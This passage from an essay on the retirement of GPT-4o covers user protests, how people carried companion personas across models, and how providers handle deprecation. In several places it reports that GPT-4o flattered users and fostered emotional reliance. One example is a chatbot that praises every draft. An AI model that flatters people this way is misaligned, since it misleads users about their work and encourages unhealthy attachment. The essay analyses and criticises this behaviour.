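The last category is the closest to disrupted work, though it also covers everyday decisions and shared memories, and 63% of its posts also mentioned trust or a relationship. So both studies found more attachment than disrupted work, with a large overlap between the two. The exact ratio is less certain because Wu has so far checked the sorting of reasons on only 200 posts, and the human checker agreed with the models less on the last category than on any of the other five main ones.

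Neither sample represents GPT-4o's users in general, because people who moved to GPT-5 without difficulty had no reason to post under #keep4o. OpenAI's figure of 0.1%, which Fortune (2026) estimates could mean about 100,000 people a day, understates demand for the model because it includes users who couldn't choose it. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) notes that the company had restored the model only for paying subscribers. If, say, 5% of users paid, then 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so, even though they had to pick it over a newer default.

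Part of the protest was about how OpenAI had acted. Lai found that posts mentioning a loss of choice were nearly twice as likely as others to make claims about rights (28% against 15%), but found no clear link between those mentions and expressions of grief. In Wu's sample, the most common demand was for OpenAI to explain itself and take responsibility, slightly ahead of the demand to restore access. Abruptly removing any popular model would probably have caused some of this anger, so the size of the campaign is an inflated measure of how much people wanted to keep GPT-4o's particular behaviour.

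### Moving a persona to another model

The best record of how people carried the model's manner elsewhere comes from Reddit. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) analyses 1,506 posts from a community for people with AI partners. Most members had met their partners on ChatGPT rather than on a dedicated companion app. Some asked the model to describe its own style in detail, saved the description, which one member called "voice DNA", and pasted it into ChatGPT's custom instructions whenever the replies drifted or the model changed. Members also kept logs of important conversations, built Custom GPTs, and retold shared stories to the new model.

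Experienced members wrote tutorials for newcomers. Roughly 5% of all posts offered this kind of guidance, and another 4% shared strategies for preserving a companion through an update. Together, these came to about 130 posts.

A saved description works much like an instruction file, so GPT-4o's manner can continue even if the user never learns it. People learn from one another how to save and reuse these descriptions, and a newcomer can learn this from a tutorial without ever having used GPT-4o. The technique works with any model, so it could easily outlast all the personas it has preserved so far.

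The copying bias that helped the technique spread is harder to identify. One member introduced a list of methods as the reason "we never lost each other" in the change to GPT-5. Readers may have followed the list because it had worked (payoff bias) or because they respected the writer (prestige bias), and nobody has traced who copied whom.

In *"Death" of a Chatbot*, Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026) found the same practices more widely. They used a model to pick out possible discussions of endings from about 308,000 posts in five Reddit communities, then read around 800 posts closely. Many users saw their companion as separate from the company's software and therefore portable, and moved it using character descriptions, exported chats, personality prompts and saved memories.

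These studies document that people tried to transfer a persona, but the evidence on whether it worked is anecdotal. One user reported partly reviving a companion on Google's Gemini. Another had moved one from ChatGPT to Kindroid, a companion app. A third, who was grieving, wrote that GPT-5's versions were "nothing like themselves". Eastern Eye reported that a woman called Rae saved her last exchanges and continued on a platform she had built herself, where the companion seemed like someone back from a long trip.

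Lai found little talk of migration in the X posts, and only 2.3% of the posts Wu studied were mainly about alternatives. This may be partly because people on X who are campaigning for OpenAI to restore the model have little reason to advertise a good substitute, and those who find one may stop campaigning. Beliefs matter too. One campaigner wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui", and anyone who believes that probably won't try moving Rui to another model.

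Members described correcting their companions for months, praising the replies they liked and objecting to those that sounded generic. The saved description therefore reflects the user's taste as well as GPT-4o's style, so even a successful transfer would not preserve the model's influence alone. A similar persona might have developed on a rival model.

Copies may also decay. Suppose a description captures 80% of what a user liked, and each new model rewrites it in its own words before retiring, again keeping 80%. After three changes of model, about half would be left (0.8³). Reusing the original file or going back to the original conversations avoids this repeated loss. *Heirloom* (2026) takes a more direct approach for models on phones, training the new model to reproduce the old one's recorded answers.

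Researchers could test how well a description of GPT-4o works by giving it to a newer model and asking GPT-4o's former users to tell the two models' unlabelled replies apart. This requires access to GPT-4o, which is due to end on 14 January for anyone outside OpenAI. Until then, outside researchers can use only the 2024 versions.

### How providers ease the change

In November 2025 Anthropic promised that, for at least as long as the company exists, it would keep the weights of every model it releases publicly or uses significantly in-house. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* acknowledges that retiring a model has downsides for people who value it. It says the company still has to retire models for now because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

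Stored weights don't affect anyone's behaviour while nobody runs them, but they make it possible to bring a model back, along with its habits. They would also let researchers compare a persona with the original years later. Some of GPT-4o's supporters want more than storage. In October 2026, one proposed that OpenAI publish the finished model without its training data or methods. OpenAI could never fully withdraw a model released this way.

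Anthropic also promised to interview each model before retirement and record any preferences it expresses. In a trial, Claude Sonnet 3.6 asked for a standard interview process and more support for users attached to particular models. Anthropic says it wrote a standard protocol and published a help page in response. If so, a retired model's suggestions became routines at Anthropic, and staff will follow the interview protocol with other models. Anthropic might have done both anyway, since they are obvious next steps for a company that has just begun interviewing models.

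Anthropic's help page *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations* advises people to try newer models as soon as a retirement is announced and compare them on the prompts that matter most. It suggests letting Claude search past chats, saving a preferred style, and keeping instructions and background material in a project. Someone who can't describe what they liked can ask Claude to review their favourite conversations and write instructions for itself. This is close to the Reddit community's method, but the new model can write the description after the old one has been retired.

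OpenAI's guidance relies more on what ChatGPT already stores. According to OpenAI's *What to expect when models change*, earlier conversations, including what users have said about their interests and goals, can carry over to newer models, although the tone may change. Users can adjust the new model's personality, and the page directs those who find the change upsetting to support. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it automatically moved the model's old conversations and Custom GPTs to the closest successors.

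Carrying over facts about a user preserves little of the old model, but carrying over whole conversations could preserve more, because models tend to continue in the style of the text they are given. A Custom GPT keeps every instruction its owner wrote for GPT-4o, including any leftover workarounds, while Anthropic's method lets the user choose which conversations to learn from. Both make the change easier by keeping something of what came before, so a smoother transition is likely to preserve more of the old model's influence.

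The protests gave GPT-4o's behaviour another way to reach later models. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 and led it to add controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The goblin metaphors may have reached a successor through reused training examples, whereas here people who were used to one model asked for the next to resemble it. OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after GPT-4o, but it had already built what it learned from the protests into GPT-5.2.

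### A retirement checklist

Organizations treat retirement as more routine. The University of Texas at Dallas publishes the date when it will remove each model from CometAI, its AI platform for staff and students. Its *CometAI Deprecated Model List* tells people to update any "workflows, API calls, custom agents, prompts, or integrations" that depend on a departing model. After the date, calls to the model return an error.

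Anyone who built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 and followed the university's recommendations would have moved it to Opus 4.6 in March 2026, Opus 4.8 in July and Opus 5 in September, with a move to Opus 5.5 due soon. Such frequent changes leave little time to discover which behaviours came from which model. The university warns that a recommended successor is the closest alternative, "not a guaranteed behavioral match".

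The list does not mention habits or norms, so nobody has to check whether staff still use a report layout, a threshold for sorting cases or a rule of thumb they learned from the old model. The university also says outputs from retired models remain valid, so a template that one of them wrote can stay in use.

The omission is reasonable because the list exists to prevent breakdowns, and a habit learned from a model still works after the model is retired. In *Are GPT-4o-mini and other models retiring from Azure Foundry as well*, Patel (2026) asked Microsoft's support forum about a retirement date for the same practical reason, to switch before a live system failed. A university would also waste a lot of time reviewing every useful thing its staff had learned from a chatbot.

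When a model is retired because of a known fault, whoever writes the notice could name the fault and ask teams which of their templates, criteria and checks might reflect it. For example, if the model tended to underrate financial risks, a team could re-examine its cut-off for marking a project as risky. If analysts now apply that cut-off from memory, updating the prompt would not correct it.

### Continuity or a clean break

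One argument for continuity is that some people had come to depend on the model. The *GPT 4o Accessibility Impacts Report*, a preliminary survey, found that 65% of 362 users with disabilities or health conditions called GPT-4o a significant or essential aid. *My Boyfriend is AI* found that about a quarter of the posts it studied described a clear overall benefit from an AI companion, while 3% described an overall harm. Both sources draw on people with unusually strong reasons to value these models, so they show that some users stood to lose a lot, but not how many.

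Developers can have similar worries without being attached to a model. In one thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user asks the company not to withdraw GPT-4.1 until a "genuine behavioral replacement" exists. In another, a user warns that losing an image model may break a game's visual identity.

Supporters of retiring GPT-4o outright point to its faults. In April 2025 OpenAI had to reverse an update that made the model too flattering. When GPT-5 came out, OpenAI said the new model encouraged unhealthy emotional reliance less than GPT-4o had. VentureBeat reports one critic's view that the campaign to keep GPT-4o was itself evidence of the problem, because the model had catered to people's preferences so well that they resisted its retirement.

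That argument is not enough on its own, because people also protest when social networks change their feeds or remove features. By the same reasoning, any product with loyal users would look manipulative. To support the critic's view, researchers would need to show that GPT-4o's flattery made people more attached than an equally useful but less flattering model would have, which the posts on X can't show. Users' accounts of what they lost may also be wrong. Many called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested that complaint across generations of the model and, as its title indicates, rejects it.

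A clean break from an old model is also hard to make, because users can prompt the new one to imitate it. Suppose an office's chatbot praised every draft, and its successor points out mistakes. An analyst who misses the praise can paste in a saved description of the old manner and get much of it back. The successor's safeguards may limit this. Fortune reports that GPT-5.2 had more safeguards than GPT-4o, including some that discourage close relationships with the model. But those would probably not stop a chatbot from overpraising a weak report.

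The two aims conflict less if people separate a model's useful habits from its faults before they save anything. An analyst could keep the old chatbot's layout and friendly tone but add an instruction to list the three weakest points in every draft. To do this, people have to judge what was wrong with the old model, and its most satisfied users may be the least able to do so.

Providers also have to decide how final to make a retirement sound. Poonsiriwong and colleagues found that users who thought a loss was reversible often kept trying to fix it, while those who saw it as final were more likely to reflect and move on. One person kept feeding archived conversations into new models, saw the companion fail each time, and called the cycle an addiction. The pattern is not firm, because the study's summary table also lists repeated attempts at fixing among people who believed the loss was permanent.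 OpenAI had already brought GPT-4o back once, and Anthropic hopes to make its past models available again someday, so some users will reasonably keep their files ready in case a retired model returns.
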